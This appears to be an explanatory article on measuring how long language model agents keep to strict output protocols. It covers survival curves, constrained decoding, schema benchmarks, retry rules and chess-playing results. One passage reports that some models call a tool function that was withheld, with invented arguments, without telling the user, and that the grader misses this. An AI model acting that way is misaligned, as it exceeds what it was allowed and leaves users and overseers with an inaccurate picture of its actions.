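# How long language model agents keep to a strict output protocol, and how to measure it

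## Strict protocols, long episodes and the quantities to measure

A language model agent acts by writing text that other software reads as commands. In many settings, it must write dozens or hundreds of replies in a row in an exact format, and one reply that breaks the format can end the run. How long an agent lasts under such a rule is a waiting time, so it can be analyzed with the same statistics that actuaries use for human lifetimes and engineers use for machine parts.

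In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), language models play full games of chess as Black under a strict output protocol. At each prompt, the model is instructed to reply with one of three commands: `get_current_board` displays the position, `get_legal_moves` lists the legal moves, and `make_move` followed by a move plays it. The move must be written as the starting square followed by the destination square.

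Suppose the model is playing Black and, after White's first move, tries to advance its king's pawn two squares. The reply `make_move e7e5` is valid, so the program plays the move and passes the turn to White. A human opponent would also understand "I'll answer with my king's pawn, two squares forward", but the program matches strings to find a command. It finds none here, so it reports an invalid action and lists the permitted forms again. The reply `make_move e7e4` has correct syntax, but a pawn cannot advance three squares, so the program reports an illegal move and gives the current position. Kolasani and colleagues print one such report, for a model that tried, as Black, to move a white knight from b6. They call unparseable replies "wrong actions" and well-formed illegal ones "wrong moves". After three failed attempts at the same turn, the model loses the game, regardless of its position.

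Other test environments make the same distinction. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) uses *ALFWorld*, a text game of household chores, with a protocol that requires some reasoning and then one action inside a pair of tags. A reply without the tags has an invalid format. If a command is properly tagged but the game cannot carry it out, the game replies "Nothing happens." and play continues. The format check also rejects any reply containing Chinese characters, a rule the experimenters inherited from earlier code. Protocols in practice often contain rules like this, which have little to do with the task but which the agent must still obey.

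### Agents, harnesses and exact form

The model in the chess example only produces text. A separate program, the harness, sends the prompts, searches each reply for a command, updates the board, and decides whether to allow another attempt and when the game is over. The model and harness together make up the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act by handling its inputs and tool calls, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tests, records every step and grades the results. In a test of protocol compliance, one program often does both jobs. As Anthropic points out, a score for "an agent" is a score for the model and its harness together. The same model will look more reliable under a harness that accepts a stray space than under one that rejects it.

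A test's designers choose how strictly to enforce its protocol. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026), a suite of simulated scientific puzzles, allows one action per turn but accepts it as a bare command, structured data or a tool call, with equivalent spellings, so that the test does not measure interface conventions. Each reply must still contain an action. In one episode the agent must find a contaminated sample among 32, by sending `TEST` with a list of samples to pool or `COMMIT` with its final answer. On its third turn it writes in prose that it will next test samples S17 to S20. The plan is sound, but the reply triggers no test, uses up a turn and returns only a list of the legal forms. Two such replies in a row would end the episode. On the next turn the agent sends the same test as a proper command and gets a result.

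A protocol can also be strict about only one part of a message. In the environment of *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the model may write any text before its action, and the harness never parses that text. But each turn must contain exactly one structured action, and a turn without a parseable action still counts toward the limit of twenty turns.

Why insist at all? The receiving software acts on particular strings in particular places, and ordinary programs have no general way to work out what a sender meant. The rules that the JSON-RPC Working Group (2010) wrote for one program calling a procedure in another show how literal this is. Messages use JSON, a text format for structured data, and parameter names must match exactly, including upper and lower case. If a subtraction procedure expects `minuend`, a call that supplies `Minuend` has not supplied it.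 The specification gives different error codes to different faults:

- A missing quotation mark can make the whole message unreadable, which is a parse error. The receiver may not even be able to tell which request failed, in which case its error message carries an empty identifier.
- A message can be readable JSON and still be an invalid request, for example with the number 1 where the name of the procedure should stand.
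- A correctly built request can name a procedure that does not exist. This is the counterpart of the illegal chess move.

These rules reach language model agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects agents to outside tools and data and builds on JSON-RPC's error codes. In many systems the harness writes the outer message and the model fills in only the tool's name and arguments, so the model has fewer chances to break the format, though it still can.

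A message can pass the check and still be wrong. In the working group's examples, a call to subtract with the numbers 42 and 23 returns 19, and an equally valid call with the numbers swapped returns −19. An agent that swapped them by mistake would follow the protocol perfectly but get the wrong answer, so a study that measures finished tasks or correct answers gives only indirect evidence about protocol compliance.

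### The measures, on five invented episodes

A protocol, then, is a fixed set of rules, checkable by a program, for the form and order of an agent's messages. A turn is one model response that must satisfy it, and a violation is a response that fails the check. An episode is one complete run, from the first turn to success, failure or a limit on the number of turns. Suppose a harness with a limit of ten turns and no second attempts runs the same agent five times:

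| Episode | Turns played | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Unparseable reply at turn 3 |
| 2 | 6 | Well-formed but illegal command at turn 6 |
| 3 | 6 | Unparseable reply at turn 6 |
| 4 | 8 | Task finished, no violation |
| 5 | 10 | Turn limit, no violation |

The agent produced 33 replies, of which 30 passed. Its per-turn accuracy, the share of turns that pass the check when all episodes are pooled, is 91%, but only two of the five episodes (40%) ended without a violation. Because the two shares can differ so widely, some benchmarks report both. *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research assistants, counts an episode as a success only if the agent answers every turn correctly, and also reports turn-level accuracy. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026), where models revise a user interface over five turns, reports the share of turns passed, the share of episodes with all five passed, and a measure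 of consecutive passes. Both benchmarks grade the quality of the work as well as its form, but they calculate the shares in the same way.

A survival curve gives, for each turn number, the probability that an episode has had no terminal violation (one that ends the run) by then. For the five episodes, it stays at 100% for the first two turns, then drops to 80% at turn 3 and to 40% at turn 6. Episode 4 stopped because the work was done, so nobody knows whether its ninth reply would have passed. Such an episode is called censored, and episode 5 is censored too. The standard estimator for survival curves uses the observed turns of censored episodes without treating the end of the episode as a violation or as proof that later replies would have passed.

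The hazard at a given turn is the probability that the first violation comes at that turn, given none before it. At turn 3 it is one in five. At turn 6 it is two in four, because episode 1 has already dropped out. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) defines its hazard the same way, but the event is an agent's first claim that ends its episode. Agents that never make such a claim are censored at step 20. The definition works for any event, so a reader has to look up which event a published curve counts.

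Horizon length is the number of turns at which the survival curve falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. The invented agent's horizon length at 50% is six turns. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines it slightly differently, as the first step at which the success rate drops below the level. With few episodes, the two definitions can give different results. At a level of 80%, for example, the invented agent's curve reaches the level at turn 3 but drops below it only at turn 6.

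Sinha and colleagues count steps, or units of task work, because a step can differ from a turn. Their models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a dictionary, and one turn can require several look-ups and additions, each of them a step. The event they measure is a wrong total, not a malformed reply. In chess, one move can take several turns. A model that requests the board, then requests the legal moves, and then moves has used three turns on one move. A horizon of 100 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its unit.

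Kolasani and colleagues stop a chess game after 100 moves by each side, so a model that spends three turns on every move would need 300 valid replies to get there. Suppose 99% of an agent's turns are valid and each turn is independent of the others. About 37% of episodes would then get through turn 100 without a violation (0.99^100), and about 5% would get through turn 300. These figures depend heavily on turns being independent and on the error rate staying the same throughout the episode.

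### Two agents with the same per-turn accuracy

Two hypothetical agents each run 100 episodes of 100 turns. This time the harness records violations but lets every episode run to the end, so each agent produces 10,000 replies. Each commits 100 violations, so both have a per-turn accuracy of 99%.

The spread agent makes exactly one violation in every episode, at turn 1 in one episode, turn 2 in another, and so on up to turn 100. The clustered agent makes no violations in 90 episodes. Each of its other ten episodes contains ten consecutive violations, at turns 1 to 10 in one episode, turns 11 to 20 in another, and so on up to turns 91 to 100. At each turn, both agents have exactly one violation across their 100 episodes, so plotting accuracy by turn gives a flat line at 99% for both and does not distinguish them.

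The survival curves, counting up to the first violation, look nothing alike. The middle column gives the case of independent errors for comparison.

| Episodes with no violation through | Spread agent | Independent errors | Clustered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 10 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Turn 50 | 50% | 61% | 95% |
| Turn 100 | 0% | 37% | 90% |

The spread agent has a 50% horizon of 50 turns. With independent errors it would be 69, and the clustered agent does not reach its 50% horizon within the hundred turns. *EvoGenUI-Bench* includes a comparison that would expose the difference. It multiplies the pass rates at each turn position to get the share of all-pass episodes expected if errors were independent, then compares this with the observed share. The product is 37% for both invented agents, but the observed share is 0% for the spread agent and 90% for the clustered agent.

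Network engineers have long faced this problem with lost packets, the small units in which the internet carries data. *One-way Loss Pattern Sample Metrics* (Koodli and Ravikanth, 2002) compares two streams of 500 packets that each lose five, a loss rate of 1%. One loses every hundredth packet, and the other loses numbers 100, 175, 275, 290 and 400. Which pattern does more damage depends on what the receiver does with an error. Some audio and video decoders patch a gap from recently received data, and they cope better when the gaps are far apart. If an agent's run ends at the first violation, bunched violations do less damage because they leave more episodes untouched.

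Per-turn accuracy also depends on when the harness stops an episode. If the harness had ended every episode at the first violation, the spread agent would have produced 5,050 replies, 100 of them violations, for a per-turn accuracy of 98.0%. The clustered agent would have produced 9,460 replies with ten violations, or 99.9%. Only the stopping rule has changed, so a per-turn accuracy is hard to interpret unless the rule is reported with it.

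Clustering can also mislead readers of survival curves. Imagine an agent that never fails in 90 of its 100 episodes and has a 10% chance of failing at every turn in the other ten. The hazard across all episodes is 1% at turn 1. By turn 11 it has fallen to about 0.4% because most of the fragile episodes have already failed, not because the agent has become better at keeping to the format. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this argument about curves that plot agents' success against task length, and notes that demographers have known about the effect for decades. It uses repeated runs to distinguish a hazard that falls within a task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

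## Deciding what counts as a violation: what structured output benchmarks check

A stricter harness counts more violations, so researchers studying long episodes have to choose their check first. Much of the experience with such checks comes from structured output benchmarks, which typically require a single reply in JSON. A schema usually specifies the required form. It is a machine-readable description of the fields a message must contain, the type of each field and the limits on its value. JSON Schema is the common language for writing schemas.

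### Four checks on one message

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse by sending JSON messages. Its task is to move 12 crates from bay B4, which holds 30, to bay B7. The schema requires a whole number of crates and the names of two bays. The right message is `{"crates": 12, "from": "B4", "to": "B7"}`. Each message in the table fails the check in its own row and passes the checks in the rows above.

| Check | Message that fails it | Fault |
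|---|---|---|
| It parses | `{"crates": 12, "from": "B4", "to": "B7",}` | JSON does not permit a comma before the closing brace |
| It matches the schema | `{"crates": "12", "from": "B4", "to": "B7"}` | The quotation marks turn the number into text |
| The current state allows it | `{"crates": 40, "from": "B4", "to": "B7"}` | B4 holds only 30 crates |
| Its values are correct | `{"crates": 21, "from": "B4", "to": "B7"}` | The task was to move 12 |

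An output complies with the protocol if it parses, matches the schema and is allowed in the current state. A program can check all three without having the right answer to the task, although the state check also needs a running record of how many crates each bay holds. An illegal chess move also fails the state check. Moving 21 crates fails the task, like the subtraction with its numbers swapped, and only a grader with information about the task can detect it.

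A benchmark's designers can move a fault from one row to another. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SchemaBench, a benchmark built from about 40,000 schemas. Some of its fields have instructions in plain English, such as one that asks for the words "penguin dog cat" in base64, an encoding that turns data into plain letters, digits and a few symbols. The schema used for checking includes the expected values or patterns for these fields, so a wrong encoding counts as a schema failure. Most other benchmarks would count it as a wrong value.

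Small settings also affect what counts as a violation. Many models wrap their JSON in the markers that chat programs use to display code, which a strict parser rejects. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) strips these markers from freely generated replies before scoring. This is fair for comparing decoding methods, but it would hide a real failure in an agent whose harness doesn't strip them. Validators also differ in whether they enforce string formats such as dates, because JSON Schema makes that check optional. A claim that output is schema-valid is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names its validator and settings.

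### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents some violations by blocking them as the model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few characters. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding engine then intervenes:

1. The engine translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that separates valid strings from invalid ones. Some engines do this before generation starts and others do it along the way.
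2. Before each token, the engine works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string. It marks those with 1 and all others with 0. This list of ones and zeros is the mask.
3. The engine multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask, which sets every forbidden token to zero, and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1.
4. The engine draws a token from the new probabilities, appends it to the text and returns to step 2. The loop stops at the end-of-text token, which the mask permits only when the message is complete.

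If the model gives token *t* probability p(t) and the mask gives it the value m(t), its new probability is m(t)p(t) divided by the sum of m(u)p(u) over all tokens *u*.

Suppose the warehouse agent has just written `{"crates": ` and the model gives 60% to a quotation mark, 24% to `12`, 6% to `21` and 10% to various words. The schema requires a whole number, so the mask removes the quotation mark and the words. That leaves 30% of the probability, which rescales to 80% for `12` and 20% for `21`. The agent can no longer send the number as text, but its chance of sending the wrong number has risen from 6% to 20%, because some of the probability of writing 12 as text has moved to `21`.

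Working out the mask is hard because token boundaries do not always match the grammar's. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single token made of two closing braces, where the first closes an inner object and the second closes the object around it. If the outer object still lacks a required field, the engine must reject the whole token, so it has to track which objects are open and which fields the model has already written.

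Constrained decoding works when the engine supports the schema. Cao and colleagues tested it on LLaDA2.2, a diffusion language model, which fills in several tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. On JSONSchemaBench schemas that two engines could both compile, 73.7% of the model's unconstrained outputs were valid, compared with 100% with either engine. But an engine given only the general grammar of JSON guarantees just that a reply parses, while one given the grammar of a particular schema can also guarantee that the reply matches that schema. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* compares the two kinds of grammar on a set of JSON tasks, and the schema's own grammar gives better results for every model tested.

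### Schemas that engines reject or loosen

JSON Schema has dozens of features, and constrained decoding frameworks support different subsets of them. The standard comparison, *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, January 2025), collected 9,558 real schemas from code repositories, web services and function-calling data. It tested six frameworks: four open-source engines and the built-in modes of OpenAI and Gemini. For each framework, it measured the share of schemas accepted without an error (declared coverage) and the share for which the output is actually valid (empirical coverage). Dividing empirical coverage by declared coverage gives a compliance rate, which estimates how reliably a framework produces valid output for the schemas it accepts.

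The table gives their results for simple function-call schemas and for hard schemas from GitHub, which have 100 to 500 fields. The shares of valid output are not directly comparable between the open-source engines and the two commercial services, because the engines ran with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the services ran their own models.

| Framework | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: valid | Hard schemas: compliance rate |
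|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported | not reported |

OpenAI's service rejected most of the hard schemas and had no failures on the rest. The open-source engines accepted far more but failed on many of them. Outlines failed mainly by timing out. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 for generation, and counted anything slower as a failure.

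An engine can also accept a schema and enforce the wrong rules without reporting an error. Geng and colleagues call an engine under-constrained if it lets invalid messages through and over-constrained if it blocks valid ones. They tested for both faults with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar had compilation errors in only 3 categories but let invalid messages through in 38. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 and let invalid messages through in one. Guidance's pattern is much easier to handle in a long-running agent, because a compilation error appears before the episode begins, while a missing rule may not show up until turn 200.

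Later work has not closed the gap. *XGrammar-2* (January 2026) reports that a new version of XGrammar compiles most of the benchmark's schemas within a millisecond, which is a result about speed. In October 2026, Cao and colleagues tested XGrammar 0.2.8 on 305 of the benchmark's schemas that their own engine had rejected, all of which combine several conditions on the same value. XGrammar accepted 298 of them, but for at least 124 it also accepted JSON that violates the original schema. For example, one schema requires a value to match exactly one of several types, including integer and number. Zero matches both, so it is invalid, but XGrammar accepts it. Cao and colleagues chose these schemas because they were difficult, so the figure is not an estimate of how often XGrammar goes wrong in general.

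Constraining output more than the format requires can also reduce accuracy. Many engines for diffusion models require an object's fields to appear in a fixed order, although JSON does not. When Cao and colleagues lifted that restriction for one model, DiffusionGemma, its accuracy on a set of function-calling tasks rose from 37.27% to 81.56%. All its outputs were schema-valid both with and without the restriction.

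Commercial services still reject many schemas. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) counts 245 rejections in tests of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, excluding calls that failed only because of rate limits. Size or compilation limits caused 132 of them, and one unsupported way of declaring extra fields caused 89. Nearly all the rejections came from Claude's interface, since GPT-5.6 had trouble with only three calls in total.

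### Truncated output, illegal messages and wrong values

A grammar cannot make a reply fit its length limit. If the reply reaches the limit in the middle of an object, the object is incomplete and does not parse. Long schemas make this more likely. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025, on converting 35 PDF documents to JSON. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts produced valid JSON. No model produced valid JSON for any of the financial filings, which used a schema of 369 fields.

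The 103 failures need to be sorted by cause before any are counted as violations. In 41 cases the reply was empty, in 31 it had the trailing comma from the warehouse example, and in nine it broke off before the end. In the other 22, the model never had the chance to reply, because Anthropic's service refused PDFs of more than 100 pages (20 cases) or the input exceeded the model's context length (two cases). A study of protocol compliance should record those 22 as faults of the setup.

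Ferguson and colleagues then repeated the experiment with each provider's structured output mode, which uses constrained decoding, and valid results fell from 51% to 37%. This was mainly because all three providers rejected the resume schema, which had produced 26 valid results out of 42 with prompting alone. They also point out that a grammar forces the model to write every required field, so a model nearing its output limit cannot skip some to finish early.

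A fixed grammar cannot perform the state check. The message that moves 40 crates matches the warehouse schema, and the engine has no access to the number of crates in B4. The harness could rebuild the grammar before every turn to exclude whatever is illegal at that moment, but this would have to be added to the harness because constrained decoding does not include it.

The largest gap in schema checks is that they miss wrong values. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents that turn a customer's words into an order. Its strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, produced schema-valid orders every time, with or without schema enforcement, but the order was right in 83.0% of cases without enforcement and 81.3% with it. With enforcement, the much smaller Gemma-2-2B also produced 100% valid orders, but only 2% of them were right. In 41.7% of cases, the model accepted an order that was unsafe to accept.

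Studies still disagree about whether enforcement itself makes the values worse. Geng and colleagues explain that it could, because a model blocked from writing the comma in 89,000 may write 890000 instead. But in their own tests with Llama-3.1-8B, all the engines did as well as free generation or better on three reasoning tasks, and the best engine raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 80.1% to 83.8%. *STAGE* (2026) finds a small loss on a task that turns source texts into JSON, where enforcement raised Qwen3-4B's schema validity from 92.1% to 95.2% but lowered its value accuracy from 69.1% to 66.9%. These effects are small compared with the gap between valid and correct messages, and their direction seems to depend on the model and the task.

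### How often single replies pass

SchemaBench results from February 2025 suggested that even getting the form right was still difficult. GPT-4o did best of the models that Lu and colleagues tested without further training, averaging 61.06% over three kinds of task: 84.47% on complex schemas, 61.56% on fields with custom formats and 37.14% on strings full of characters that need a backslash in front of them. Small open models often failed to produce valid JSON, with 23% of replies from Llama-3.2 3B and 36% from MiniCPM-3 4B failing to parse. Reinforcement learning, with a reward based partly on whether the output passed the validator, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 36.45% to 79.67%.

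By April 2026, producing a valid reply had become easier than getting its values right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and scored both the validity of the reply and the share of its values that exactly match the reference answer. The newest models, such as GPT-5.4, date from early 2026. Singh and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. The "image" tasks supply scanned pages converted to text, and the "audio" tasks supply meeting transcripts, so the scores do not depend on a model's ability to process images or audio.

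| Source | Records | Schema-valid replies, worst to best model | Best value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 85.8% to 99.9% | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) |
| Images | 209 | 74.6% to 99.5% | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) |
| Audio | 115 | 53.9% to 99.1% | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The benchmark grades values strictly. "United States" earns nothing where the reference says "American", a correct list in a different order loses points, and a reply that breaks the schema scores zero on every value. More lenient grading would narrow the gap, but hardly enough to explain 23.7%. The validity column matters more for protocol compliance, and its results are weaker than the usual claim that models have mastered JSON suggests. On text, the median model matched the schema in 97.5% of replies, so one reply in 40 failed. On the long meeting transcripts, GPT-5.4 matched it in only 86.9%.

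Singh and colleagues also turned on the providers' schema enforcement for three models on the audio tasks. Validity rose by about ten percentage points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4, and no model reached 100%. One plausible cause of the remaining failures is the 2,048-token limit on replies, because a reply cut off at that limit can be invalid even with enforcement on.

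Very short replies fail much less often. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, in each of five formats, without enforcing the format. Of 27,280 replies, 91 (about one in 300) contained no recoverable answer. YAML, another text format for data, accounted for 56 of the 91, and JSON for one.

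A strict harness would have counted far more than those 91, because Parikh's parser fell back on the last word of the raw text when a reply lacked the requested format. Two of the models, Granite and MythoMax, produced valid CSV (a simple table format) only about 1% of the time, yet the parser still found a usable word in most of their replies. A better indication of strict compliance is how many of the 44 models kept to the format in at least 90% of their replies, which was 43 for JSON, 39 for CSV and 37 for YAML.

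### What multi-turn tool benchmarks score

Tool-calling benchmarks are closer to the conditions agents work in, because the model has to call functions over a whole conversation. The best known is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. For single calls, it parses the call and compares the parts with the expected function and arguments, so it checks form and values together. Its multi-turn section has 800 tasks. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) reports that a task counts as correct only if the state of the simulated system and the agent's responses both pass their checks at every turn.

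Even this strict-sounding check can miss a plain violation of protocol. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, examined BFCL conversations in which the benchmark withholds a function for one turn and supplies it on the next. While the function is missing, the agent should tell the user so, but some models call it anyway with invented arguments. The grader skips turns on which the reference solution makes no call, and the agent has usually caught up by the end of the conversation, so the run passes.

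The effect varies by model. xLAM-2-70b, an open model trained specifically for tool calling, passed 76.5% of these conversations but gave a recognizable refusal in only 17.0%. GPT-5.4 refused in 65.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in 66.5%. Zhao and colleagues identify refusals by key phrases, which could miss some, so they also had two people review 200 cases. For the smaller xLAM-2-8b, the model called the withheld function in 92.3% of the reviewed cases with no detected refusal. A protocol that ends the episode at the first illegal call would have stopped those runs at that point.

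*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, November 2026), a newer benchmark, covers 11,004 functions from public web services. Each of its 2,620 dialogues starts with a vague request, which the agent has to clarify, and continues with two follow-up requests from a simulated user. The best of nine agents resolved 69.6% of the requests but resolved all three in only 39.8% of the dialogues. If the three requests succeeded or failed independently, the second figure would be at most about 34%, so successes cluster somewhat within dialogues.

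Both figures measure task success. Another language model reads each part of the dialogue and decides whether the answer fully met the user's need. An agent that sends a malformed call, reads the error and tries again can still get a full score. ToolSandbox, an older benchmark of this kind, is closer to a protocol check in one respect, because it defines some events as "minefields" and gives a run that triggers one a score of zero, whatever else the run achieved.

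### The same message later in an episode

The warehouse agent could send `{"crates": 12, "from": "B4", "to": "B7"}` on three different turns. Bay B4 starts with 30 crates, so the first two messages leave six, and the third, though identical, fails the state check. A benchmark that scores each reply separately would pass all three.

Whether a call is a violation can also depend on the order of calls. If the protocol requires a stock count between any two moves, a second move made directly after the first is a violation, even though the bay still holds enough crates. The withheld function in BFCL is a real example, since the same call is illegal on one turn and correct on the next.

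The model's input also changes. Each of Parikh's prompts opened a fresh conversation, whereas an agent on its fortieth turn works from a record of its 39 earlier replies and the harness's responses. BFCL provides some evidence of the effect of longer input, because it includes a long-context version of its basic multi-turn tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, passed 61.0% of the basic versions and 44.5% of the long ones. The share of conversations in which it made at least one recognizable tool call fell from 100% to 88.0%. Malformed calls, answers in prose or an overfull context window could each explain that drop, and telling them apart would require a record of what went wrong at every turn.

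## Setting the rules of the episode: retries, forfeits and evidence from long games

When a reply fails the check, the harness can end the run, ask again, or substitute a default action and continue. The same model, under the same check, can last seven turns with one of these rules and hundreds with another. Much of the evidence comes from long games, because they have exact rules, can last a hundred moves, and come in versions with very different penalties.

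### Choices in the harness

Harnesses differ in how leniently they parse. In the chess test by Kolasani and colleagues, the error message includes an instruction to reply "exactly" with a command, but the harness only searches the reply for a command it recognizes. An early version required an exact match. That worked for OpenAI's models but not for many of the models added later, so the developer switched to a looser pattern search. The test therefore accepts replies with other text around the command, which software that compares whole strings would reject.

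The number of attempts varies even more. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of planning tasks and games, allows up to ten retries after illegal moves before the model loses automatically. The chess test allows three attempts, and the puzzle suite *Openhagen Worlds* allows only two bad replies in a row. A limit also needs a rule for when the count resets. SWE-agent, a 2024 system in which a language model fixes software bugs by typing commands, ends a run after three malformed replies in a row, so one good reply resets the count. Kolasani and colleagues describe their limit as three attempts per conversation turn, but their error analysis just counts "more than two" bad replies. If the count ran over a whole move, three bad replies would lose the game even if there were good replies in between.

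Feedback affects what a retry measures. After an illegal move, the chess harness reports the position in a compact notation that includes castling rights, which the ordinary board display leaves out. The model may therefore have more information on its second attempt than on its first, which makes the second attempt a different test. Some harnesses correct the error without telling the model.

The harness also determines whether the model still sees its bad replies. SWE-agent deletes malformed replies from the history once the model produces a valid one. The chess harness starts a new conversation for every move, so a bad reply can influence only the rest of that move. If models tend to repeat errors they can see in their context, these two harnesses will record fewer errors than one that keeps every reply in the history.

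An error can also waste time instead of ending the run. In *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), two models play a video game in which one sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. Each reply must contain reasoning and then a single action in XML tags, within 1,000 tokens. The harness treats any model error as a decision to wait. In the turn-based version, each turn by the model handling the bomb takes three seconds off the game clock, so a malformed reply from that model wastes three seconds.

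A mission ends when the models solve it, make three mistakes, or run out of time. Malformed replies would therefore show up as timeouts, along with slow or confused play. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the real-time version, where the clock keeps running while the models write. Four of them timed out on 50% to 90% of their missions, but nobody can tell from those outcomes how much of the lost time was due to formatting. Parekh and colleagues kept their harness minimal because a richer one would mix the abilities of the surrounding software with those of the model. The rules still had a large effect, since stopping the clock while the models wrote raised their average success on single-puzzle bombs from 9.5% to 24.4%.

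Researchers can get both strict and lenient results from one set of runs if they allow retries and log every failed attempt. As long as the prompt doesn't mention the retry rule, the strict and lenient harnesses send the model the same messages until its first violation, so researchers can compute the strict survival curve from the lenient logs. They can't compute the lenient curve from strict runs, which end at the first violation and don't show whether the model would have recovered.

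### What three attempts are worth

Suppose that 10% of an agent's attempts are invalid. With no retries, the chance of reaching turn 100 without a violation is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the harness allows three attempts at each turn and errors are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1^3, so 0.1% of turns end the run and about 90% of episodes get through turn 100.

But errors on the same turn are unlikely to be independent. On a retry, the model is answering nearly the same prompt, and whatever caused the first failure (a misread position, or a habit of explaining itself before acting) is probably still there. Suppose the first attempt at a turn fails 10% of the time, as before, but each retry has a 50% chance of failing. Each turn then has a 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, chance of ending the run.

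| Rule and agent | Turns that end the run | Episodes that get through turn 100 | Horizon length at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 10% | 0.003% | 7 turns |
| Three attempts, independent errors | 0.1% | 90% | 693 turns |
| Three attempts, half of retries fail | 2.5% | 8% | 28 turns |

The second agent with retries also makes more invalid attempts, about 15% of the total compared with 10%, but this explains only a small part of the gap. If errors at a 15% rate were independent, about 70% of episodes would still get through turn 100. Most of the gap comes from invalid attempts occurring together on the same turn.

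If the first attempt fails with probability *a*, each retry fails with probability *b* given that the previous attempt failed, and the harness allows *k* attempts, then the share of turns that end the run is *a* × *b*^(*k*−1). Each extra attempt multiplies this share by *b*, so its value depends on how often the model repeats a mistake. With the ten retries of *SPIN-Bench* (eleven attempts in all), the agent that fails half its retries would get through turn 100 in 99% of episodes. An agent that fails 95% of its retries would do so in only 0.2%, even though both fail equally often on the first attempt. Good feedback can reduce *b* below *a*. If only 2% of retries failed, three attempts per turn would get 99.6% of episodes through turn 100.

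Readers can't separate *a* from *b* when a study reports only how many runs ended in failure. Reporting first-attempt failures and failed retries separately lets them estimate what would happen under a different retry limit.

### LLM CHESS in full

Besides its limits on attempts and game length, the chess test allows a model only ten conversation turns per move. The opponent in the main experiment picks legal moves at random, because Kolasani and colleagues first wanted to know whether a model could finish a game at all. They played 30 games per model, not counting those cut short by a timeout or service error, and later added more games for many models. The newest models tested date from April 2025, and later models have long since overtaken them.

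Kolasani and colleagues report that failures to follow instructions ended 71.9% of games for models without special training in reasoning and 24.4% for reasoning models. They describe these figures as averages over the 44 models that scored above zero (29 without reasoning training and 15 with it), but their results for individual models give averages of about 41% and 9% for that group. The published figures match if one adds the 35 other models, which lost every game through such failures, and counts three of them as reasoning models. The published averages therefore seem to cover all 79 models, and the 44 that scored above zero followed instructions considerably more reliably than those averages suggest.

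The averages also hide a lot of variation. These results include the additional games:

| Model | Games | Lost through bad replies | Lost at the ten-turn limit | Ended in checkmate | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium reasoning) | 48 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini (medium reasoning) | 159 | 0% | 0% | 68.6% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 60 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4 32K | 33 | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
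| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84 | 3.6% | 26.2% | 9.5% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 51.6% | 6.5% | 22.6% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 45 | 88.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 6.7% |

GPT-4 32K, a model from 2023, played chess badly, failing to beat a random opponent within 100 moves in 32 of its 33 games. But it made about 3,200 moves in those games without once using up its attempts. DeepSeek-R1 played better chess but lost more than half of its games by breaking the protocol. Long-run compliance and skill at the task are separate abilities here, and reasoning training is neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance.

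Losses at the ten-turn limit need separate treatment. Usually the model kept asking for the board and the legal moves without making a move, and every one of those requests can be a valid command. Claude 3 Haiku lost 90% of its games at this limit, and GPT-4.1 Mini lost about a quarter. Kolasani and colleagues count these losses as instruction failures, which is reasonable if the protocol requires a move within ten turns. If the protocol only covers the form of each message, the same games would contain no violation and would be censored when the harness stopped them.

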